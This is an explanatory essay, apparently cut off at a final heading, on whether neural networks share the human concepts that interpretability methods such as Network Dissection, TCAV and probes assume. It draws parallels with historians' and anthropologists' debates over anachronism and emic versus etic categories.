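# Do AI models use the human concepts by which their internals are judged?

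## How human concepts enter the evaluation of a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their output through a long chain of arithmetic. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, and nobody can tell what those numbers do just by looking at them. So researchers describe the inside of a model with concepts they already have. For example, they look for a lamp detector in a network that classifies photographs, or for a pattern in a language model that separates true sentences from false ones.

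Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Xeno-Interpretability* that most interpretability research starts with concepts people chose before examining the model. Their examples range from grammatical number and sentiment to refusal, deception and political perspective. The model may sort its inputs by the same concepts, or by some other distinction that usually gives the same result. In the second case, the description will fit the model only on inputs where the two agree.

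Two terms keep these possibilities separate. An evaluator's category is a human-defined class used to sort inputs, behaviour or internal states in an assessment. A model's category is a distinction that the model encodes and computes with, whether or not people have a word for it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. They also note that researchers have mostly studied the concepts that people readily understand.

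### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a transformed list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron, or unit. In the image networks of the early work, each unit produces a grid of numbers, one for each patch of the picture. Each layer of a language model produces a separate list for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

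An activation that is a list of four thousand numbers marks a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, called activation space, just as a list of three numbers marks a point in three-dimensional space. A direction is a line through this space along which some property appears to increase or decrease. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) tracks how striped a picture is. A picture with activation (2, 1, 3) scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0, and a picture with activation (−1, 0.5, 3) scores −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2, so the first picture should be more striped.

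Researchers work with directions rather than single units, which would be simpler, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review the evidence for this in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Directions work better, but the idea that concepts correspond to them remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have changed a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations, but they have also found concepts with a different shape, such as weekdays and months, which lie on a circle.

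Three tools recur throughout this literature. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a human label from activations. An intervention is a change made to activations during processing to see what changes downstream. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### Four places where a person decides

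A researcher's own concepts enter the evaluation of a model's internals through the labels, the examples, the naming and the score. Suppose she wants to know whether an image model has a concept of stripes. She chooses the label "striped" rather than "banded" or "high-contrast", then collects pictures that she counts as striped and others that she does not. When she finds a unit or direction that responds more to the striped pictures, she names it the stripe detector, although those pictures have other things in common that it may be responding to. She then computes a score and decides how high it must be.

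In what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, researchers propose concepts that the network might use and then look for components that correspond to them. They contrast this with reverse engineering, in which researchers first break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. Reverse engineering can put off the choice of labels, but a person still has to look at the pictures or sentences that make a component respond most strongly and choose a word for them.

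The decisions are unusually easy to see in two methods from 2017 and 2018, because every step is explicit. Both methods are old by the field's standards, but their basic techniques, matching a component to a label and fitting a direction to examples, are still used daily.

### Network Dissection: matching units to a fixed list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to count the units in an image network that correspond to a concept people recognise. They assembled a broad set of human-labelled visual concepts, recorded how each unit responded to them, and measured the fit between every unit and every concept.

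Bau and colleagues first merged several existing image collections into one, which they named Broden. It has well over a thousand labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and for most of these a person has marked the exact pixels that the label covers. Every label corresponds to an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped labels with fewer than ten sample images and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". A pixel marked in one source collection as the left front leg of a black cat therefore has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, but not "left" or "front".

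The second step turns a unit's response into a region of the picture. For each unit, the researchers found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of locations across the data set. They then enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture and kept the area above that level as a mask, which marks the pixels where the unit counts as active.

The third step compares this mask with the mask that people drew for a label. The score is the number of pixels the two masks share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers:

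$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on picture $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the mask of label $c$, and the sums run over the pictures. IoU stands for "intersection over union", and a perfect match scores 1. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a label covers 120, and they share 60, they cover 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels together, so the score is 60/160 = 0.375.

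Bau and colleagues set a much lower threshold than that, counting a unit as a detector for a label if its score exceeded 0.04. In the example just given, nine shared pixels out of 100 and 120 would be enough, since 9/211 is about 0.043. A low threshold is partly justified, because a unit that is active on 0.5 percent of the pixels cannot score above 0.1 on a label that covers 5 percent of them, even if it never fires outside the label. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a good defence of using the method to compare networks, which was their purpose, but it gives much less support to the claim that a particular unit detects lamps.

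When a unit passed the threshold for several labels, Bau and colleagues kept the label with the highest score. Because the labels come from a fixed list, even the best match can be wrong. A unit might respond only to left legs, for which Broden has no label. If left legs make up half of all leg pixels and the unit covers exactly those, it scores 0.5 on "leg", more than twelve times the 0.04 threshold, and counts as a leg detector. That description would be wrong about what the unit distinguishes, and the score would not show the error. Bau and colleagues did warn that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden "will not score well for interpretability", but a poor score can still exceed 0.04.

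Their own results contain milder cases. In a network that classifies scenes, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where the annotator had written "windows". The annotators may have been right, or neither label may fit. They also asked people to judge the method's labels on units for which raters had already accepted a human description. The raters approved 71 percent of the method's labels at the fifth and last convolutional layer but only 37 percent at the first, compared with 91 and 82 percent of labels written by people. Most of the shortfall at the first layer arose because the colours and textures in Broden, the method's list of concepts, could describe only a minority of the units there.

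A further experiment supports the method. It applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth layer, which mixes the units together but loses no information; a suitably adjusted network would give exactly the same outputs as before. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent. If the original matches had arisen by chance, because the list of concepts was long and the threshold for a match was low, the mixed units should have matched about as many concepts. The original units therefore line up with human concepts more than chance explains. However, a low count does not prove that a concept is missing, because the rotated layer contains all the information the original did.

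### TCAV: a direction from the user's own examples

Users can choose which concepts to ask about instead of working from a fixed list. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017; conference version 2018) presented a method for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They describe an interpretation as a function that translates from the space the model works in to the space people think in.

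The user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, say of striped things, along with a set of random pictures. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Very few examples may be enough. For one set of tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

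So far this is a probe. What TCAV adds is a measure of whether the direction matters to the output. For a picture $x$, a class $k$ such as "zebra" and a layer $l$, the sensitivity to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

In this formula, $f_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for "zebra", and $v_C^l$ is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how fast the zebra score would rise if each entry of the activation increased slightly. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the stripe direction is again (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.14. This is positive, so moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

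The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 gives a score of 0.8. Only the sign counts. A picture with a sensitivity of 0.14 contributes as much as one with a sensitivity of 14.

Kim and colleagues point out that any set of pictures yields a direction, even a random set. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, each time contrasting the concept's pictures with a new random set, and accept the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer. It guards against noise, but not against a property that all the example pictures happen to share. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the direction partly reflected the suits in the pictures of chief executives.

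The TCAV paper tested how well its scores follow what a network really uses by building a case with a known answer. The experimenters trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy each network lost, which showed whether it had relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores agreed closely with these results. This is real evidence for the method, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters had put both candidate concepts in the pictures themselves and knew which two to compare.

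Later work raises doubts about the scores in ordinary use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews findings that the scores can shift substantially after small changes to the concept's examples, and that adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent results for the same concept. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports earlier research in which different example sets for one concept gave quite different directions. If two sets of pictures give different directions for "striped", the user has to ask which of them, if either, the model uses.

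### What examples leave open

The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, traces these troubles to a common source, which is that all the methods he reviews specify or detect a concept through some of its instances. He relies on an old distinction between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal, has a head and usually has fur. The instances these methods use are only part of a concept's extension, and the same part is compatible with many meanings.

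Räz criticizes Network Dissection using what philosophers of science call the "bad lot" argument. Someone who picks the best explanation from a limited set cannot be sure that the true one was in the set. Letting people look at the active regions and choose their own descriptions would remove the limit, but several descriptions can fit the same region. Räz suggests that where we see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every shiny tube in the data is a plane, counting overlapping pixels cannot distinguish the two.

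He considers TCAV somewhat better because a user can keep adding examples, including awkward ones such as matte planes and shiny tubes that are not planes. In practice, the examples run out, and the method finds only what a flat boundary can separate. He also considers feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an artificial picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible. This requires no example collection, but a person still has to say what the picture shows, and some pictures look like nothing in particular.

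His review also draws an analogy between networks and colour vocabularies, since both have to fit many distinctions into limited room. Languages differ in how many basic colour words they have, and when the number changes, the boundaries of all the colours move. If sets of concepts in a network behave the same way, testing one label at a time could find something roughly like "red" but miss that the model divides the whole range differently.

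Räz thinks the evidence shows that networks learn substantial relations between concepts that nobody labelled for them, but he questions how reliably we identify those concepts. As a partial remedy, he proposes combining methods, because TCAV and feature visualisation go wrong in different ways and agreement between them would mean more than either result alone. This should help with errors specific to one technique. It helps less with the human contribution, since the same person may choose the examples for TCAV and name the picture from feature visualisation. He also proposes using artificial data sets in which the intermediate concepts are known in advance, which avoids this problem but tests the methods on simpler material.

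Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured the problem in *Probing the Probes*. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of a standard image network, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For "horse", for example, they then collected pictures without horses that the probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to detect pictures like those. None of the second probe's training pictures contained a horse. When tested on detecting the actual objects, the second probes were right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing.

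The network may well still have a category of horses. The experiment was about probes, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude only that accuracy cannot show which concept a probe has captured. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a high score whether the model shares the category "horse" or tracks fields, fences and brown hides, which happen to correlate with it.

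## What historians and anthropologists say about imposing one's own categories

Historians have argued about a similar problem for most of a century. A historian who looks for democrats in seventeenth-century England will find people who said democratic-sounding things, much as a researcher who trains a probe for "horse" will find a direction that responds to horses. In both cases the investigator supplied the category and still has to work out whether the people, or the network, had it too. Historians call it anachronism to describe past people with concepts that were not available to them. Anthropologists have the same worry about living people in other societies, and they distinguish emic categories, which the people being studied use themselves, from etic categories, which the observer brings.

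### Reading the past as a path to the present

The Whigs were an English political party, and Whig histories described England's past as a long advance towards parliamentary government. *The Whig Interpretation of History* (Butterfield, 1931) applied the label to any history that studies the past "with direct and perpetual reference to the present".

Butterfield's main example is the Reformation. A Whig historian starts from the religious liberty of the twentieth century, asks who deserves credit for it, and traces it back to Martin Luther. Protestants then look as if they were fighting for the future and Catholics as if they were resisting it. Butterfield prefers a historian who tries to understand sixteenth-century people themselves, by asking why they were so given to persecution. He thought that modern liberty came out of the clash between the two sides, and that often neither had wanted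 the result.

The trouble starts with selection, because no history can include everything and the Whig historian decides what to leave out by asking what mattered for the present. Butterfield compares this bias to a magnet. Someone who goes to Luther looking for modern ideas can pull out a hundred genuine quotations that seem to prove the resemblance, but this removes them from the setting in which they had a different point.

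Butterfield allowed that historians may be unable to avoid some reference to the present, and that assumptions do no harm as long as the historian knows they are assumptions. The fallacy, in his view, is to organise the material by an assumption, forget having done so, and then present the resulting pattern as something learned from history. A researcher who names a direction after the pictures used to find it runs much the same risk.

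Many historians of science now use "Whig history" to mean applying our categories to people who lacked them. Jardine (2003) notes in *Whigs and Stories* that Butterfield's 1931 book never objects to this, and that Butterfield himself wrote about ancient and early modern "science". The earliest case Jardine could find of a historian of science using "Whig" as a reproach dates from a conference session in 1961. At that session, the social historian Peter Laslett had asked what it could have meant to be a scientist in the seventeenth century, and had warned against calling every correct idea of the period an anticipation of modern science. By the 1970s and 1980s, historians of science who complained of Whiggishness were mostly objecting to phrases like Aristotle's "biology" and Descartes's "epistemology".

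Choosing a historical topic because it matters today is a separate fault from describing it in modern terms. A historian can commit the first while using the terms of the period, or the second while writing about a forgotten dead end. The second fault is closer to the question about models, and its best-known critic is Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought.

### Skinner's rule

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Skinner attacked historians who read the classic political texts as answers to a fixed set of timeless questions. He argued that their expectations about what a writer must have been discussing lead them to produce several kinds of mythology instead of history.

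Skinner uses the term "mythology of doctrines" for the mistake of turning a writer's few passing remarks into a theory on a topic that the historian expected to find. In the fourteenth century, Marsilius of Padua made some remarks about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars, who know the doctrine of the separation of powers, have debated whether he founded it. But the doctrine originated some two centuries after his death, in a discussion of how Rome turned from a republic into an empire. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle and was not writing about political freedom. Skinner equally criticizes the scholars who denied that Marsilius held the doctrine, because they too searched his text for it without asking whether he could have meant to contribute to a debate about it.

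In the "mythology of coherence", a historian smooths a writer's changes of mind into one system. John Locke defended a markedly authoritarian position in his early works, yet historians present the liberal views he held in his fifties as simply what he thought. In the "mythology of prolepsis", a historian describes an act by what later came of it, and in the "mythology of parochialism", a historian fits an unfamiliar idea to a familiar one. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a study of how historians of science use present-day knowledge, recalls Skinner's example of the Levellers, a seventeenth-century English movement that wanted to extend the vote. A historian who calls this an argument for democracy can easily credit the Levellers with wanting a modern liberal democracy, including a welfare state.

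Skinner's remedy is that a historian may not say that people meant or did something if they could never have come to accept that description as correct. The description can use words they never used, since someone might accept a new description after hearing it explained. But a fourteenth-century pamphleteer against the pope could not have agreed that he was trying to contribute to an eighteenth-century French constitutional debate. Skinner adds that an account of someone's behaviour must not depend on "criteria of description and classification not available to the agent himself".

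This last condition is much stricter, and Bouterse objects that it would rule out every sociological or psychological explanation. He thinks Skinner's real subject is action. An action involves a more or less conscious intention, so a description of it has to use terms the person could have been conscious of. The argument has little force where no intention is involved. For example, a doctor can say that a medieval villager died of bubonic plague, whether or not the villager would have accepted the diagnosis.

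Andrew Cunningham, a historian of science, used a similar argument about intention to deny that there were any scientists before the modern period. According to Bouterse, Cunningham holds that science is like a game because nobody can play it without knowing that they are playing. In his view, earlier investigators of nature knew they were doing natural philosophy, whose purpose was to know God through nature. If he is right, historians who look for precursors of modern science pick out the parts of this earlier work that resemble it and discard the purpose that unified them.

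Peter Dear, another historian, replied that natural philosophy was not always about God and that some nineteenth-century science still was. He accused Cunningham of assuming that each activity has a fixed essence, and Cunningham accepted the description. Bouterse finds this revealing because, to argue that the past lacked our category of science, Cunningham needed sharp definitions of "science" and "natural philosophy", and he drew the distinction between them in the present. Even a historian who insists that the past was very different is still using his own categories.

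### Did Priestley discover oxygen?

In 1774 the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, the calx of mercury, with a burning lens and collected the gas that came off. A candle burned in it with a remarkably strong flame, and he later found that a mouse survived in it longer than in the same amount of ordinary air. Priestley called the gas, which chemists now call oxygen, dephlogisticated air. Like most chemists of his time, he believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which the surrounding air absorbs. In his view, a candle under a glass goes out when the air can hold no more phlogiston, and things burn very well in air that contains little or none because it can absorb a great deal.

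Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, reversed this account. He argued that burning things take a substance out of the air, and he named that substance oxygen.

"Priestley collected oxygen" is true whatever we call the gas, because it describes what was in his vessel, but "Priestley believed that he had collected oxygen" is false, because he did not think of the gas in that way. Whether he discovered oxygen depends on what "discovered" means. If it means producing the gas and noticing its unusual properties, Priestley has a good claim, although Carl Wilhelm Scheele in Sweden had made the gas earlier and published later. If it means recognising the gas as a substance that burning uses up, Priestley did not do it, and he rejected that account for the rest of his life.

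By a strict standard, Lavoisier also lacked the modern concept of oxygen. He thought all acids contained oxygen and chose a name for it that means "acid-former", but hydrochloric acid contains none. A person can therefore share part of a modern concept, and anyone who ascribes the concept to them needs a criterion for how much of it is enough.

Priestley's and Lavoisier's concepts lead to the same judgements in a wide range of cases. Both men would expect a candle to burn more brightly in the new gas than in ordinary air. But they would disagree about the air in a jar where a candle has gone out. Lavoisier would say it has lost its oxygen, and Priestley that it has filled with phlogiston. Suppose a modern chemist went through Priestley's notebooks and marked every sample of air as rich or poor in oxygen. Her labels would closely match his judgements of how dephlogisticated each sample was.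 If she looked only at that match, she would credit him with the concept of oxygen.

Bouterse distinguishes two kinds of anachronism. A conceptual anachronism applies a concept to a time when it was not available, such as saying that Priestley collected oxygen in 1774. A causal anachronism claims something that could not have been the case, such as that Priestley set out that year to isolate Lavoisier's oxygen. Historians should always avoid causal anachronism, but conceptual anachronism is harmless unless it also introduces a causal one.

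Some things depend on people having the concept of them. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls such categories interactive kinds and gives attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as an example. Once the category exists, schools and doctors act on it, and people who know they fall under it may behave differently, so the condition could not have taken its present form without the label. Oxygen, by contrast, is unaffected by what chemists call it. If Cunningham is right, being a scientist is more like having the disorder, because it depends on people having the concept of a scientist.

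### The case for using present-day concepts

Guicciardini (2021) observes in *Anachronism(s) in the history of mathematics* that historians often treat anachronism as almost a moral sin, yet many have defended it as inevitable or even desirable. David Hull argued in "In Defense of Presentism" (1979) that historians write for readers in the present. Bouterse cites Hull's comparison with translation, where it makes no sense to publish a book as its own translation. Similarly, a history of Priestley's chemistry written only in Priestley's terms would not help most readers understand it.

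The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that some statements are true of an event even though nobody present could have made them. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is an example, since nobody in 1618 knew how long the war would last. Historians could hardly write without such sentences. They conflict with Skinner's rule only if the historian also claims that someone in 1618 meant to start a thirty years' war.

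The historian of science Rupert Hall went further and argued that his own field was an exception. He reasoned that the charge on an electron does not depend on anyone's theories, so a historian of physics knows the right answer to the problem that past physicists were working on, and the history will inevitably be one of progress. Bouterse replies that this misses Butterfield's point, because even if science has certainly progressed, that does not explain why people thought as they did. For example, the presence of oxygen explains why Priestley's candle flared up, but not why he called the gas dephlogisticated.

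Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too soon, because it explained some things that Lavoisier's system did not, such as why metals have so many properties in common. Even if he is wrong, a historian who treats "dephlogisticated air" as a clumsy name for oxygen risks missing how the older concept helped the people who used it.

Jardine considers conceptual anachronism indispensable for interpreting and explaining the past. He calls it "vicious" only when it makes nonsense of past deeds and works, which he thinks is rare in recent writing by professionals. His examples of the benign kind, taken from two other articles on the subject, include using modern epidemiology to reconstruct the horrors people faced in the Black Death and using modern astronomy to make sense of Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century claim to have measured the parallax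 of Mars. In both cases, the historian uses modern science without attributing knowledge of it to people in the past.

When a historian wants to describe how past people saw things, Jardine applies a test from the philosopher Peter Winch that is looser than Skinner's. The historian's category must not clash with the whole range of significance that people at the time attached to the deed. By this test, people can have a category without having a word for it. Jardine dates biology from when researchers adopted a common programme for studying living things and built laboratories and teaching around it, whether or not they used the term. The test is imprecise, and he accepts some explanations that seem to fail it. For example, a historian may say that a man acted from class interests he was unaware of, as long as the historian also explains why he was unaware of them.

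Historians can also correct their categories as they go. Adrian Wilson and T. G. Ashplant doubted this, arguing that present-day categories can survive any amount of research because historians organise their research around them. Their example was the contrast between science and magic in accounts of the seventeenth century. Bouterse thinks they were too pessimistic. A historian who brings that contrast to the archives also brings expectations, for example that different people practised the two. If enough of those expectations fail, she has reason to give up the contrast, and historians of the period did come to doubt it.

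### Emic and etic

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s from the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic". Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, trace the two words from linguistics into anthropology. Phonetics describes the sounds of all human languages in a single notation, while phonemics describes the sound differences that speakers of one language use to tell words apart. English speakers distinguish r from l, so "rip" and "lip" are different words. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" quite differently, and a phonetician would record two sounds, but both have said the same word.

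Pike extended the contrast to all behaviour. An etic description uses a classification that the researcher devised in advance to compare societies. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one society treat as significant. Two politicians might make the same statement in parliament, one to promote a bill and the other to block it by using up the time. They have done the same thing in an etic description but different things in an emic one.

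People need not be conscious of an emic distinction. Few English speakers could explain what a phoneme is, yet the contrast between r and l shapes what they hear. A linguist can test for this without asking them to explain it, by swapping one sound for the other and finding out whether they hear a different word. Pike's emic categories are therefore ones that people use, whether or not they can report them, and an evaluator looks for a similar kind of category in a model.

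The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted both words in the 1960s but used them differently. He wanted anthropology to be a science that explains customs by their material causes, and thought that the people studied were often poor guides to those causes. His best-known case comes from southern India, where Hindu belief forbade the slaughter of cattle. Male calves there were significantly more likely to die than female calves. Farmers told him that they fed both alike and that the males died more often because they were weaker. But farmers in the area had no use for males to pull loads, and Harris concluded that they were culling them by pulling them away from their mothers' teats.

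The farmers would presumably have rejected this description, so it is a hard case for Skinner's rule. Harris has strong evidence that more male calves died, which can be shown without knowing what anyone thought. But "culling" also suggests a purpose. The death figures make that purpose plausible but cannot establish it, because neglect from habit would produce the same numbers.

Pike and Harris debated in 1988 before an audience of about six hundred anthropologists. Pike thought a fieldworker starts with etic categories, as a linguist starts by writing down sounds, and replaces them after learning which differences matter to the people being studied. He pointed out that members of a family can say they are having breakfast, and not merely eating together in the morning, only because their culture supplies the category. Harris regarded etic description as a goal in its own right. He thought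 etic categories must help predict and explain how societies differ, but the people described need not approve of them.

Pike also objected that scientists' categories are just the emic categories of scientists. Harris answered that if this were the whole truth, there could be no science of human social life, and that scientists' categories are special because people built them for worldwide comparison. Both can be right, because a category may come from one community and still predict what happens in another. That success would justify using the category, but would not show that the second community thinks in those terms.

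### What carries over to models

The same distinction applies to an evaluator's claims. If she sorts a chatbot's answers into harmful and harmless, her classification is etic. It can be judged by Harris's standard, which is whether it predicts the answers' effects in the world, even if the model classifies them differently. But if she writes that the model knew an answer was harmful, she ascribes a concept to the model, just as someone who writes that Priestley believed he had oxygen ascribes a concept to him. She then needs evidence about how the model itself classifies answers.

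Skinner's rule is harder to apply, because it needs somebody who could accept or reject a description. An image classifier cannot answer questions about itself. A language model can, but it learned its vocabulary from human writing, and its developers then trained it further on how to answer. It may fluently agree with an account of its own processing in human terms whether or not the account is correct. Harris complained that ethnographers teach their informants how to teach them, so the "local" categories they record are partly the ethnographers' own. With a language model, much of this teaching happens in training, before anyone questions it about its processing. Its testimony is weaker than that of a farmer who denies culling calves, because the farmer can draw on his experience of living with them.

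The charge of anachronism is also less serious for a model trained on human writing. In 1774 Priestley could not have had Lavoisier's concept of oxygen, because nobody had it. A model trained on a large part of the internet has processed many sentences about sentiment, deception and most other things that an evaluator might ask about. Those categories were available to it, but whether it computes with them is an open question. A network trained only on unlabelled photographs is closer to Priestley's position. Hacking's interactive kinds may also have a counterpart here, since people write about how AI models behave, and developers train later models on what they write.

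Evaluators have a great advantage over historians because they can run experiments. Butterfield thought the past too tangled for anyone to trace a single modern fact back to a single cause. He remarked that we do not know where Luther would have been if his movement had not suited the ambitions of princes. Evaluators can test counterfactuals by running the same network on the same picture with the field behind the horse replaced by a street, or by intervening on the network's activations. To distinguish Priestley's concept from Lavoisier's, historians depend on Priestley having written something about the jar in which the candle went out, because that is the case where the two concepts differ. An evaluator who can think of a case that would separate two concepts can usually construct it.

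### Models without a history

Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, objects to explaining a finished model without its training history, which is nearly the reverse of Butterfield's objection to explaining the past by the present. In her example from biology, Europeans once saw a cuckoo's egg in a nest as the host bird's chance to show Christian hospitality, and only an account of how such habits evolved made it clear that the host was being tricked. Similarly, a tidy pattern in a trained network may be a leftover from an early stage of training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect with no function.

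One of Saphra's examples concerns grammar. Researchers have claimed that language models produce more similar activations for words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure, which suggests that the models process sentences hierarchically. But closely linked words, such as "football" and "match", also tend to occur together, and that alone might make their activations similar. Both explanations fit the finished model, but training provides some evidence for hierarchy. Models learn short-range patterns early and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases, as one would expect of a hierarchical learner. Saphra concludes that we can be more confident that some language models are hierarchical.

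She had nearly made the mistake herself. She and her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of input differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in its own region, but one cluster might have been slower runs still on their way to the other. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved earlier in training, helped them choose between these explanations. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others crossed over to the better cluster.

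She proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints, which takes little effort. She does not claim that this is always necessary or ever sufficient. Researchers still need interventions to support claims about causes, but interventions can put a network into conditions that did not occur in training, and strange behaviour under those conditions may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

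An evaluator who compares checkpoints can also fall back into Whig history. If she trains a probe for "grammatical subject" on each checkpoint, its accuracy may well rise over training. But the early model may have sorted words by which ones tend to occur together, a distinction that was useful at that stage and has nothing to do with subjects. Concluding from the rising accuracy that it had a rudimentary concept of a subject would repeat what historians did when they read the young Locke as a liberal in the making. To find out, she would have to examine what that checkpoint separates and uses before asking what it later became.

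## Deciding what would count as sharing a concept

Whether that early checkpoint had a rudimentary concept of a grammatical subject depends partly on what counts as having the concept. Suppose a probe can predict the label from the model's activations, but deleting that information doesn't change the model's output. One researcher could cite this experiment to report that the model has the concept, and another could cite it to report that the model lacks it. An evaluator who chooses her criterion after seeing the results can easily settle on one that they happen to meet, so she has to choose it beforehand.

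### Three grades of sharing

"The model shares our concept" can mean three things, each stronger than the one before. Grammatical number is a simple example. Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" with either "waves" or "wave".

The weakest claim, presence, is that a probe can tell from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. A stronger claim, use, is that the model relies on this information, so that changing it changes the verb. The strongest claim, match, is that the model also draws the line between singular and plural where people draw it, even for awkward subjects such as "scissors" and "each of the boys". Match also requires the model to connect number with other concepts as people do, for example by pairing plural subjects with "themselves".

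A model's concept can match a human one to different degrees. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and so has only partly learned addition. Before claiming a match, an evaluator should decide how much agreement is enough and on which cases.

Presence has an exact definition in information theory. The entropy of a label, written $H(Z)$, is the average surprise at learning its value. If half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular, the entropy of number is 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and an activation $h$ is the part of this surprise that disappears once the activation is known:

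$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Nobody can calculate the last term directly for a large network, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the fact that a probe's expected loss is never smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits about number.

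This standard is easy to meet, because almost everything carries information about many other things. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person navigating with the map doesn't use that information.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding also gives a test for each condition.

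To test whether a model uses information about the property, an experimenter removes that information from an activation, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the model does its task worse. Removing the information and leaving the rest alone are both difficult. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The change must reduce the certainty of every successful probe that is a plausible guess at what those layers do. If the layers compute only linear functions, for example, only linear probes qualify. She regards the question of which probes qualify in general as open.

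Changing one property without affecting others is hard because a single activation carries information about many properties. Suppose the experimenter removes grammatical number from the model's activations for the sentence about the man and the children, and the model then gives "wave" and "waves" equal probability. This could be because the model was using number, or because the edit also scrambled information about which words belong together, so the model could no longer identify whether "man" or "children" is the subject.

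The misrepresentation condition requires that an activation can be wrong. A model misrepresents grammatical number when its activations generally track number but, for one sentence, the later layers treat a singular subject as plural. A model with no information about number does not misrepresent it. Harding's test is to push the activation towards the correct label and see whether the output improves.

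Some accounts of information rule out such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a state carries the information that something is true only if that thing is certain, given the state and the right background conditions. On this view, a state can never carry false information. Mutual information allows for mistakes on some inputs because it is an average over many.

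Yetman offers four conditions, none of which concerns misrepresentation. The state must carry information, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. Behaviour can be robust without being successful. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will get lost every time, but he is still using the map. This is awkward for Harding's test of use, because taking the map away might improve his navigation. An evaluator can deal with such cases by checking whether the output changes in the way the label predicts, whether or not it gets worse.

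### The frog and the fly

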